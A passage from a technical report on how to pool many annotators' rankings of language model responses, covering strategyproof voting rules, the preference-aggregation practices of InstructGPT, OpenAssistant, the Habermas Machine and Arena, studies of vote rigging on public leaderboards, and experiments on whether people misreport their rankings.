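Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible average reward, where n is the number of annotators. For thirteen annotators, that's less than 8%. The proof turns the learning problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It shows that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator, who may want the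 opposite of what everyone else wants, or always choose between the same two options, which may be worthless to all of them. This is a worst case, and the loss is much smaller when annotators mostly agree.

Their own method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, gives up exact strategyproofness. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make an annotator's answers most probable.) It works in four steps:

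1. Estimate each annotator's weights separately from her comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median across annotators, one feature at a time.
4. Judge each possible behaviour of the model by its lowest value over all these medians, and choose the behaviour for which that value is highest.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give length the weights 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. The average is 4.2 and the median is 3. If the last annotator acts as though her weight were 90, the average jumps to 20.4 but the median stays at 3. She could move the median only by reporting a weight below 3, which would move it further from the 9 she wants.

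Some incentive to lie remains because the developer has to estimate the weights. The upper bound on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This holds only if her comparisons cover all the kinds of behaviour the model could learn, whereas standard guarantees for RLHF require good coverage only of the best behaviour. The loss in average reward shrinks as the panel grows, provided the number of comparisons per annotator also grows fast enough.

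The method also relies on the strong assumption that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. It needs this because it takes the median of each feature separately. A model would satisfy the assumption if its responses could be made longer without becoming more detailed, or more cautious without becoming longer. A pool of five finished responses doesn't satisfy it, because the developer has to take each response with all its features. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to an annotator who cares only about which of the five make the shortlist.

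### Drawing an annotator at random

A simpler way to make honesty safe is *random dictatorship*, in which the developer draws one annotator at random and follows her ranking. An honest ranking gets an annotator what she wants most if she is drawn, and her ranking has no effect otherwise. The rule is also anonymous if every annotator is equally likely to be drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it is strategyproof and respects unanimous preferences when rewards are weighted sums of features. They also show that, under this assumption, one trained model can reproduce the lottery's average effect on every annotator, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to put a randomly chosen person in charge.

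Another strategyproof rule in their paper takes a separate vote on each question the model will face, where every question has two possible answers. An annotator gains nothing by exaggerating, since only the direction of her preference counts. They assume that the developer already has each annotator's reported weights, and do not address how to estimate those weights from noisy comparisons. The running example has five responses to one prompt, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again and this rule does not help.

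The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it never picks a response that nobody ranks first, even if everyone values it highly. Suppose each of the thirteen annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, and all of them value one further response at 0.99. Random dictatorship then gives an average reward of 1/13, while the shared response would give 0.99.

Random dictatorship also requires annotators' first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't fully reveal. Kim and colleagues show that no method can therefore carry it out from comparisons alone. They propose a weaker protection that works with comparisons and caps the probability of winning that a group can secure for its favourite by misreporting. The cap rises with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole panel. This limits how far a group can become over-represented,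 but an individual annotator may still gain by lying.

For a shortlist of two, the developer can pick one of the thirteen annotators at random and keep her top two responses. This is strategyproof for any annotator who most wants her two favourites on the list. But it selects A and B with probability 7/13, so the developer will often get two near-copies.

Drawing two annotators and letting each choose one response would add variety, but then honesty is no longer always best. Suppose annotator 1 ranks A B C, annotator 2 ranks A C B, and whoever chooses second gets her highest-ranked response that is still available. If both are honest and annotator 1 chooses first, the list is A and C. If annotator 1 instead reports B A C, she gets B and annotator 2 picks A, so the list contains annotator 1's two favourites. If annotator 1 chooses second, the list is A and B whether or not she lies. Her misreport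 is the same kind of free riding that occurs under proportional approval voting.

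## Records of systems in use

Four projects have published some detail on how they combined people's judgments for language models. None used a rule designed to produce a shortlist.

| System | Who judged | People per set of responses | Merging rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 contractors | usually one | a reward model fitted to all pairs | a score for any response |
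| OpenAssistant (2023) | volunteers | three, in the published settings | ranked pairs | a full ranking |
| Habermas Machine (2024) | groups of about five | the whole group | Schulze method | one statement |
| Arena (since 2023) | anyone who visits the site | one | Bradley–Terry fit | a full ranking of models |

The first three are finished projects and use older models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is still running.

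### One annotator per prompt

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked model responses. OpenAI chose them partly by how well they recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers.

A contractor ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, because this produces comparisons faster than showing responses in pairs. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but the reward model overfitted because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. They didn't shortlist the best responses, because the reward model learned from the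 bad ones too.

Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to save money, so there were usually no multiple rankings to merge. For a single prompt, this is the random dictatorship described in the previous section. Contractors' preferences are pooled only across prompts, when one reward model is fitted to rankings from different contractors.

Pairs of contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. We would expect this rate if one response in each pair were better and each contractor independently picked it 84% of the time. We would also expect it if, for every pair, 84% of contractors firmly preferred one response and 16% firmly preferred the other. The agreement rate alone therefore can't distinguish errors from differences in preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that having several people label each example would help identify disagreements. They add that a minority's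 judgments might deserve extra weight when a text affects that group more than others.

The contractors received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and skip the prompt if the intent was very unclear. The instructions put helpfulness to the user first when contractors produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A contractor following them could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders at the two stages. The model tended to hedge when a direct answer would have been better, and the researchers suspect that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

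### Three volunteers and ranked pairs

OpenAssistant, an open project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations in 35 languages, merged several people's rankings of the same responses. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) explain in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that they didn't want to rely on single annotators because people's preferences vary so much. Volunteers playing the assistant also wrote most of the replies, so this is mainly a record of how people ranked human writing.

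The published settings require three rankings, which the project merged by ranked pairs, and allow at most two replies to a message. With two replies and three volunteer annotators, ranked pairs, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all reduce to majority vote. The project changed its settings over time, so some messages may have had more replies, and then the choice of rule could matter. Ties could also occur. If three annotators rank three replies in a cycle, every majority is 2 to 1, and the paper's description of the method includes no rule for choosing which majority to drop.

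The project then turned the merged ranking into pairs and trained a reward model on them, so a 2 to 1 verdict counted as much as a unanimous one. The ranked pairs method, not the Bradley–Terry fit, therefore determined the order of the replies to each message. Given the thirteen annotators' rankings, a reward model trained this way would put A first instead of C, as one fitted to majority verdicts does.

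The configuration for one of the project's trained models lists "top_k: 2" beside this dataset. This may mean that the model learned only from a shortlist of the two highest-ranked replies to each message, but Kilcher and colleagues don't explain the setting.

The volunteers could read the guidelines for ranking, which told them to

- read every reply and put accuracy and helpfulness first;
- penalize missing warnings, poor formatting and superfluous detail;
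- rank a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one but above an incorrect one;
- ignore their personal beliefs and the length of the reply.

These rules should reduce disagreement caused by different readings of "helpful". Annotators are also asked to apply the project's standard instead of their own taste, so the rankings are poor evidence of what the volunteers liked. The guidelines don't mention ranked pairs or explain how the project would combine the rankings.

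Volunteers earned points for their work, and more points if others ranked their replies highly. They therefore had a personal reason to care about the outcome, as the theorems on misreporting assume. But the points only counted toward a place on a leaderboard, which is a weaker motive than money. A small number of very active users contributed much of the dataset, so they had far more influence on the trained model than an occasional volunteer, even though the merging rule treated the annotators of each message alike.

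### A simulated election before a real one

The Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind, writes statements on political questions that people with different views can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe its two levels of voting. The procedure is as follows:

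1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
4. The members rank those four themselves, according to how far they agree with each, and the Schulze method picks one.
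5. The members criticise the winning statement in writing. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank these too, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The *Schulze method* compares responses through chains of majorities. A chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority, and one response ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the cycle with nine annotators, A beats B with 6 votes, B beats C with 7, and C beats A with 5. A's chain to C has strength 6 and C's chain to A has strength 5, so A ranks above C. The method gives the order A B C, as ranked pairs does, and it always selects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

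The four statements that members rank are the closest thing to a shortlist in any of these projects. The system produces them by running a single-winner election four times, each on a new set of drafts, and the rule does nothing to make the winners differ. If each set contained responses like the five in the running example, the concise one would win every time and the group would choose among four versions of it.

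Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which near-copies don't split the vote, which is sensible when one model writes all the candidates. But Chooi and colleagues point out that this protection applies only if every member ranks the copies next to each other, which people may not do with two drafts that differ by a sentence. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Tessler and colleagues also chose the rule for its resistance to strategic voting. This resistance can only make manipulation harder or rarer, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any anonymous rule that picks one of four statements can sometimes be manipulated.

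A more serious objection is that the Schulze method follows the majority, although the system is supposed to find common ground. In a group of five, three members who agree can get the statement they want whatever the other two think. Chooi and colleagues describe a case with 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, because the method's protection against copies makes the 99 neutral statements count as one.

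They would use a single-winner version of the veto core instead. A group of 30% of the members could then block any statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In the running example, the six annotators are 46% of the panel, so they can block a response if they all prefer more than 54% of the pool to it. This removes A and B. The other seven can block D and E in the same way, which leaves only C.

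It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Tessler and colleagues compared the content of the texts and found that minority opinions did influence the winning statements, but this is an average and may not hold for a particular group. Members also preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That figure measures the whole system, including how well its language model writes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule.

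Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In the simulated round, their votes were replaced by the second model's predictions, which were based on what they had written. If the model predicted a participant's views badly, a statement she would have liked could be eliminated before she saw it.

### Votes on models instead of responses

Arena is a public website where anyone can compare language models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt and receives responses from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before learning the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported more than 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

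Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so normally only one person judges a given pair of responses, and the votes can't show whether a second person would have disagreed. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and publishes a ranking of models. The ranking may help a developer decide which model to sample from, but not which of its responses to keep.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models on the site at about 300. If Arena paired models evenly, a new model with 1,000 votes would have met each of the others only three or four times. Its rank depends mostly on the statistical model's assumption that one score per language model can predict all the results. Arena shows new and leading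 models more often and reweights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling.

The policy also lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. They receive the results privately, along with conversation data they can use to improve the model. If a company tests ten equally good versions, the highest score will mostly be due to luck. Arena guards against this by marking such a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Fleisig and colleagues mention earlier criticism that private testing gives some companies more data than others, though the extent of the problem is disputed.

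Of the four projects, Arena gives its annotators the clearest published account of the merging rule. It explains on its website that their votes feed a Bradley–Terry rating, which it compares to the ratings of chess players. It adds, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes make the scores more precise, but extra votes from the same enthusiasts increase those people's share of the total and can make the ranking less representative of everyone else.

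### False votes on public rankings

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, so companies have a motive to interfere with the votes. The published figures come from researchers' tests of how vulnerable such rankings are, not from attacks made to promote a product.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that about a thousand false votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of the site. Fleisig and colleagues used a released set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and found that changing fewer than 2% of the votes raised many models by two or three places. With up to 10,000 votes, one model rose by twenty places, but models already near the top were harder to move.

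The 2,000 false votes make up two per cent of that dataset, but they equal more than half of the roughly 3,600 contests in which the average model took part. The number of votes per model is therefore a better guide to safety from false votes than the total. New models are the most exposed, because Arena may list them after 1,000 votes. Outsiders can't add false votes to a small panel in this way, but each annotator has more influence, supplying 7.7% of the rankings in a panel of thirteen.

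Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people can vote, and checks for malicious users. The researchers who made the thousand-vote estimate worked with Arena's developers to add further defences, including login and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. By their analysis, the new measures make an attack substantially more expensive. Hiding the models' names offers less protection than it appears to, since Fleisig and colleagues found it surprisingly easy to tell which model wrote a response.

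Another defence is to look for suspicious votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested two methods. One suspends users who cast the same kind of vote many times in a row. The other discards a vote when earlier results made the opposite outcome very likely. The paper concludes that thorough protection is difficult.

Discarding unlikely votes also removes honest ones. If one model is expected to beat another 90% of the time, about one honest vote in ten goes to the weaker model. A filter that rejects those votes makes the stronger model look unbeatable and excludes the preferences of people with less common tastes. It also favours the existing ranking, because an improved model needs unexpected wins to rise. Login requirements and rate limits don't have this problem, since they don't depend on how someone votes.

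### Current practice and missing rankings

Much less is public about how companies now collect rankings for training. Kilcher and colleagues complained in 2023 that such data often remained proprietary. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes the usual methods in general terms. Annotators typically compare two responses at a time, and developers often convert longer rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Developers also commonly reduce several judgments of a pair to the majority's verdict, which implies that many projects ask more than one person about the same pair.

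These practices offer little guidance to a developer with thirteen full rankings. They suit projects that need to train a reward model on as many prompts as possible, where a second opinion on an old prompt costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. A developer making a shortlist for expert review cares about the few responses at hand, so another annotator may help more than another prompt.

The records also don't show which merging rule works best. Finding out would require merging the same individual rankings by several rules and comparing the resulting lists. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one judgment. OpenAssistant's paper describes releasing each reply's merged rank, which can't be used to tell whether the vote was 3 to 0 or 2 to 1. Arena releases only part of its data, and even the full set would seldom contain two people's opinions of the same responses.

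Individual rankings still wouldn't reveal whether annotators were honest, because none of the four projects recorded what people privately preferred alongside what they reported.

The Habermas Machine comes closest to having the data needed to compare pooling rules. Its second model was trained on real rankings, in which each member of a group completely ranked the same four model-written statements. The LessWrong explainer reports that this training data is public. However, the groups are small and the statements are about British politics.

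## Tests on collected and simulated rankings

The theorems cover every possible profile, including many that no panel will produce. Running the rules on data can show how often they fail, as long as the data resemble annotators' rankings. Four studies have used data to test ways of pooling people's judgments.

| What the study tested | Data | Is there a known right answer? | What the design can establish |
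| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists taken from a Bradley–Terry ranking | simulated users, based on Arena votes | no | whether such lists can fail a large group |
| Fourteen rules for choosing several winners | simulated voters and 56 real profiles | no | how often each rule breaks a given condition |
| Asking people to predict others' answers | 432 paid online workers | yes | which method comes closest to the truth |
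| Removing inconsistent annotators | real ratings of how harmful prompts are | no | how much the result depends on who is counted |

The first and last of the four studies use data about language models, and the other two come from research on voting. None of them compared shortlists made from several people's real rankings of responses to the same prompt.

### The same comparisons from different people

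*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) begins with six language models, a to f, and two invented populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a b c d e f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, ten groups of equal size each have a different ranking, all with f in fourth place. In both populations, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairwise contest by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same ranking, a b c d e f.

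Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one she likes best. In the first population, 40% of users can choose only among the three models they like least, while in the second, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Local stability distinguishes the two populations because it limits how many people may prefer the same omitted option to everything on the list. Haghtalab and colleagues use the laxer limit of 1/k, so a list of three fails if more than a third of users prefer one omitted model to all three. The list a, b, c therefore passes in the second population but fails in the first, where replacing c with f would make it pass.

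A rule that uses only the pairwise totals can't make that replacement in just one of the two populations, because their totals are identical. The populations differ in which comparisons come from the same person. In the first, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b and c, while in the second, nobody who prefers f to a prefers it to both b and c. A developer can tell the populations apart only by asking each person several questions and keeping that person's answers together. Full rankings, like those of the thirteen annotators, already contain this information.

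### Finding a stable list

The method in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* fills the list in rounds. The first round fills about half the places, the second about a quarter, and so on. Each round considers only the users whom the earlier rounds served badly, and has three steps:

1. Find a lottery over lists of s models, where s is the number of places to fill in this round. On average, no more than about 1/s of the remaining users may prefer any one model to everything on the list drawn.
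2. From the lists in this lottery, choose the one that serves the most users well. A list serves a user well if she likes its best model at least as much as the best model on a random draw from the lottery at least a quarter of the time.
3. Set aside the users who are now well served. At most about a quarter remain for the next round.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the share of users who prefer any one omitted model to the whole list is at most about 16/k. A well-served user who prefers an omitted model x to everything on her round's list must also prefer x to a random draw from the lottery at least a quarter of the time. The average user does so at most 1/s of the time, so at most 4/s of the round's users can be well served and still prefer x to the list. In the first round s is k/2, which gives 8/k. In the second round s is k/4, which gives 16/k, but only a quarter of the users are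 left, so they amount to 4/k of the total. The later rounds add 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of 16/k.

This is sixteen times the limit that local stability sets. For a list of five, 16/k is more than 100% of users, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is informative only for lists of more than sixteen models, and the list must be longer still to allow for errors in estimating what users want. The bound of 46.5% for Condorcet winning sets of five is 2.3 times the limit. But it requires full rankings, while the method here needs a number of comparisons per user that grows roughly in proportion to k.

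That number can still be large. In one simulated run with a list of five, the method sampled 18,540 users, and the median user had to make 38 comparisons. Few visitors to a public website would make that many. A panel that ranks every response doesn't need the method, because a program can check every possible list directly.

A leaderboard also needs an order in which the top k models form a good list for every k. One method computes separate lists of one, two, four and eight models and so on, then joins them in that order, leaving out repeats. Any top-k list then contains a complete earlier list at least a quarter as long, so the proven factor rises from 16 to 64. A second method adds one model per round. It has no strong guarantee but did slightly better in the simulation.

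### A simulation built from Arena votes

Haghtalab and colleagues tested their method on simulated users because it chooses each question based on earlier answers, so they couldn't run it on Arena's recorded votes. From a set of votes that Arena released in 2025, they took the top 20 models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking for each category. They then generated each user's ranking by randomly varying one category's ranking, with more users for categories that had more votes.

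A number φ between 0 and 1 controls how much users' rankings vary within a category. Each additional pair that a user orders differently from her category's ranking multiplies the probability of her ranking by φ. This is another form of the noise model of Procaccia, Reddi and Shah. A φ of 0.1 corresponds to ordering each pair as the category's ranking does 91% of the time, 0.5 to 67%, and 0.9 to 53%, which is close to guessing.

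The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for lists of four and five when φ was 0.1, only for lists of five when φ was 0.5, and never when φ was 0.9. Both new methods produced stable lists of every length at all three settings, which is much better than their guarantees require.

The published category rankings suggest why the violations occur at those lengths. An early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in two categories that together contain 30% of the simulated users, but sixth in the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. That 30% is below the 33% limit for a list of three but above the limits for lists of four (25%) and five (20%). A list of six includes the preview, so the violation disappears.

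If that's the cause, the violation is mild. In the larger of the two categories, the second choice is the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is first in the Bradley–Terry ranking. In the other, it is the model ranked second. Most of these users therefore find a close substitute on the list, unlike the 40% in the invented population, who get their three least favourite models. Local stability counts both cases as violations because it ignores how much worse off people are. In the sample rankings for this setting, both new methods put the preview and the final version in the top three, though a developer who wants variety might prefer only one of them.

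The simulated users also limit the conclusion. Each belongs to a single category, but a real visitor may ask for both code and poems. Within a category, the simulation treats all disagreement as noise around one ranking, although the paper's main objection to Arena is that it does the same across all users. Nobody measured φ from real users, even though the result depends on it. The simulation shows that a Bradley–Terry list would fail a plausible population, but not that Arena's ranking fails its actual visitors.

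### Checking for solid coalitions

A developer who has only pairwise results can't always check proportionality for solid coalitions, which protects groups of annotators who all rank the same set of responses on top. In an invented example, two panels each choose two of three responses. In the first panel, half the annotators rank A B C and half rank C B A. In the second, half rank B A C and half rank C A B. Every pair of responses splits the annotators evenly in both panels. Under the Droop quota, any response that more than a third of the annotators rank first must be on the list. The first panel therefore requires A and C, while the second requires B and C, even though the pairwise results are the same.

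Haghtalab and colleagues prove that longer questions don't solve this. If each annotator ranks only k of the responses, no method can always determine whether a list of k is proportional, however many annotators take part. A method that uses randomness can't guarantee a probability of success above k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for a list of two. They leave open how many questions per person would be enough. Their proof doesn't apply when every annotator ranks the whole pool, so a developer who cares about this condition has a good reason to collect full rankings.

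### How often rules break fairness conditions

A rule that can violate a condition may rarely do so. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often fourteen rules violate thirteen conditions. Their simulated profiles have 50 voters and five to seven candidates, and range from full agreement among voters to random rankings. They generated 25,000 profiles for each combination of settings and tried every list length. They also used 56 complete profiles from PrefLib, an online library of real preference data.

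The table gives the percentage of cases in which each rule violated each condition on the real profiles with seven candidates. The majority test is Gehrlein's, and the two fairness conditions use the Hare quota.

| Rule | Majority test | Solid coalitions | Local stability | Average of all thirteen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | 13.6 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Bloc | 14.4 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
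| Single transferable vote | 25.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Single non-transferable vote | 59.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| Random list | 84.1 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 30.3 |

(In theory, the single transferable vote never violates the solid-coalition condition. Caiata and colleagues attribute mismatches of this kind in their simulations to how they broke ties.)

Borda guarantees neither fairness condition, but it satisfied both in most cases. On the simulated profiles with seven candidates, it had the lowest average of the fourteen rules, at 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for the single transferable vote. On the real profiles, the two rules had nearly the same average. The candidates that most people rank fairly high often include something each sizeable group likes, so a developer who uses Borda will often get a list that is acceptable for minorities without aiming for one.

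The averages shouldn't decide the choice of rule, though. Seven of the thirteen conditions concern picking individually popular candidates and six concern representation, so a different selection of conditions could change how the rules rank. Some conditions also imply others, so the average can count one failure several times. The rates also vary greatly with the kind of preferences. A developer who knows her panel is split into camps should look at how a rule treats camps, because a rule with a low average over all kinds of panel may still leave one camp out.

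Tie-breaking also affected some results. In the study's version of Chamberlin–Courant, each voter approves of her top k candidates, and the rule counts how many voters have at least one approved candidate on the list. It violated 19.5% of the conditions on the simulated profiles, not much better than the 23.7% for a random list. Many lists can give every voter an approved candidate, and the study chose among them alphabetically. When it instead favoured lists that give more voters a second approved candidate, the rate fell to 6.1%. The study didn't test the version that picked A and D for the thirteen annotators, which uses Borda points and produces fewer ties.

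Caiata and colleagues also trained neural networks to choose lists that break as few conditions as possible. On simulated profiles like those in their training data, the networks did better than every existing rule, with an average violation rate of 1.7%. On the real profiles with seven candidates, their average was 10.2%, more than three times Borda's. There are few real profiles, but a gap that large suggests that simulated voters can be a poor guide to real ones, and the simulated Arena users may be too.

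### Asking annotators to predict each other's rankings

All these rules fail if most annotators make the same mistake. If a fluent response contains a wrong dosage that only a few annotators notice, any rule that weights all annotators equally will tend to rank it too high, and adding annotators will make this error more likely.

The *surprisingly popular* method is meant to detect such cases by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of others' answers. It picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether São Paulo is the capital of Brazil, and 65% say yes, but on average they predict that 80% will. "No" gets 35% of the answers against a predicted 20%, so the method picks "no", which is correct. It works because people who know the right answer often know the common mistake too, and expect others to make it.

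In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) extended this to rankings of many items. They recruited 432 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them about 36 countries ranked by population, 36 films ranked by box-office earnings and 36 paintings ranked by auction price. Each question showed five items. Participants ranked them or picked the top one, two or three, and in most versions also predicted what others would answer.

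Merged rankings that used the predictions were closer to the correct order than those that Borda, Copeland and most other standard rules produced from the votes alone. The better of two versions corrects the ranking of each group of five and then merges them. The other merges the votes first and then corrects pairs, and only matched the Schulze method. The gain was especially large for paintings, where few people know the prices. A statistical model fitted to the answers estimated the share of experts at below 20%.

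When participants chose two of the five items and predicted which two items others would choose, the better version also placed more of the truly highest items at the top than Copeland did. This simple format did about as well as full rankings with full predictions, so a developer could use the method without asking annotators for much more work.

Hosseini and colleagues made the task easier by using the correct order to choose the groups of five, so that neighbouring items in a group were six places apart. They found that wider gaps generally improved accuracy. A developer doesn't know the correct order beforehand, and the best few responses to a prompt may be nearly equal in quality.

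A more basic problem is that sometimes there is no correct order. Suppose the seven annotators who prefer A to D assume everyone agrees with them, while the other six know exactly how the panel is split. The average prediction is then that 79% prefer A. Only 54% do, so the method picks D, simply because the majority doesn't know that tastes differ. Predictions could help a developer find the response with the right dosage, but they are a bad way to choose between a concise response and a detailed one.

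### Inconsistent annotators

Annotators who would rank the same responses differently on another day are a problem for every pooling rule. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such annotators in two existing datasets. In one, where people scored a model's responses, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, PluriHarms, 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. When the same person rated two differently worded versions of one request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure is based on only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

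The finding that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts comes from PluriHarms and relies on a different measure of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variation in her ratings within a theme by the variation across random sets of prompts she had rated. A ratio well below 1 means she rates prompts on the same theme similarly, and they count a high ratio as inconsistency.

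Removing the inconsistent annotators made the panel stricter, because the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. If the inconsistent annotators had only added random noise, removing them would have changed the average little. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

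It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. Prompts on one theme can differ a lot in how dangerous they are. A careful annotator who rates a request for self-harm statistics at 10 and a request for methods at 95 gets a high ratio, while one who rates everything on the theme at 90 gets a low one. Ratings near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The study had no correct answer to check the verdicts against, and it leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model. It does show that changing which annotators are counted can affect the result as much as changing the rule.

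The effect of filtering out annotators depends partly on the rule. Suppose a filter removes two of the seven annotators who rank A B C D E. A then loses to every other response by 6 to 5. Ranked pairs, Kemeny and Copeland switch from A and B to C and D, and Borda switches from C and A to C and D. The single transferable vote and Chamberlin–Courant still keep A and D, because five annotators are enough to earn A a place and four are enough for D. Rules that represent groups can therefore be less sensitive to a few doubtful rankings when the panel is closely divided, although such rankings can change the shortlist under any rule.

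A developer who collects rankings can test consistency by showing each annotator some of the same responses again after a few days, in a different order, and counting how many pairs change places. This is more direct than comparing ratings within themes, and it would catch people who answer at random without penalizing those who make sharp distinctions. She should also set the cut-off for removing annotators before she sees the shortlist, since otherwise she could pick the cut-off that produces the shortlist she prefers.

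## Experiments on whether people misreport their rankings

A researcher can recognise a false ranking only if she knows the true one, so laboratory experiments assign preferences to participants. Each participant learns how much money she will get if each option wins, and an honest ranking lists the options from the highest payment to the lowest. The experiments below all come from the study of voting. Participants chose among labelled options instead of judging model responses, and their votes didn't train or steer a model.

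### Borda voting in groups of three

Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested the Borda rule on 144 people, mostly students, in Bonn. Groups of three ranked four options by giving them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, which produces the same winner as Borda scores. The payments made a b c d the first participant's true ranking, b a c d the second's and c b a d the third's. If all three rank honestly, b wins with 10 points, a gets 9 and c gets 8.

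The first participant saw everyone's payments, while the other two saw only their own. She could make option a win by reporting the ranking a d c b, which would cut option b to 8 points and earn her an extra €1.50. In half of the sessions all three voted at the same time, and in the other half she saw the others' votes before casting her own.

Participants who saw the votes took about half of their opportunities to get a better result. Among those who knew only the others' preferences, just 14% tried. The lie is risky if the others might make mistakes, because it leaves *a* ahead by only one point, and *c* wins if the second participant then swaps *a* and *c*.

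Yet few of the people who knew only the others' preferences were honest. The table covers all 72 of their decisions.

| Reported ranking | Share | Result if the others are honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a b c d (honest) | 24% | b wins by one point |
| One that makes a win, such as a d c b | 14% | a wins |
| b first and d last | 47% | b wins by two or three points |
| Anything else | 15% | varies |

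The largest group moved their second choice to the top. Many explained that they wanted to avoid getting their third or fourth choice. Kube and Puppe call this *satisficing*, securing an acceptable result instead of pursuing the best one.

The satisficing habit protects people when the group picks one winner, but it can hurt them when the group keeps a shortlist. If the group kept two options, honesty would give the first participant a and b, her two favourites. If she reported b a c d instead, a would drop to 8 points and tie with c for second place. If she reported b c a d, a would miss the shortlist. The lie that makes a win is no better, because it leaves b and c tied for second place.

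Kube and Puppe later repeated the experiment with 96 new people who knew nothing about one another's preferences. Under Borda, someone who considers all the others' possible votes equally likely does best by reporting their true ranking. Even so, about a quarter of these participants misreported. Questionnaire answers suggest that some people who had taken the trouble to come felt they should do more than copy down the order of their payments.

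### Approving options for several places

In *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman, Mattei and colleagues (2019) studied lists of up to three winners. The 104 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, saw five options, the payment for each and the number of votes each had so far. They could approve as many options as they liked. In some rounds they voted last, and in others one or three more ballots were still to come. Scheuerman and colleagues count a ballot as truthful if it approves every option with a positive payment.

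| Places to fill | Truthful | Approved only their few best | Highest expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 51% | 26% |
| 2 | 34% | 44% | 38% |
| 3 | 46% | 34% | 50% |

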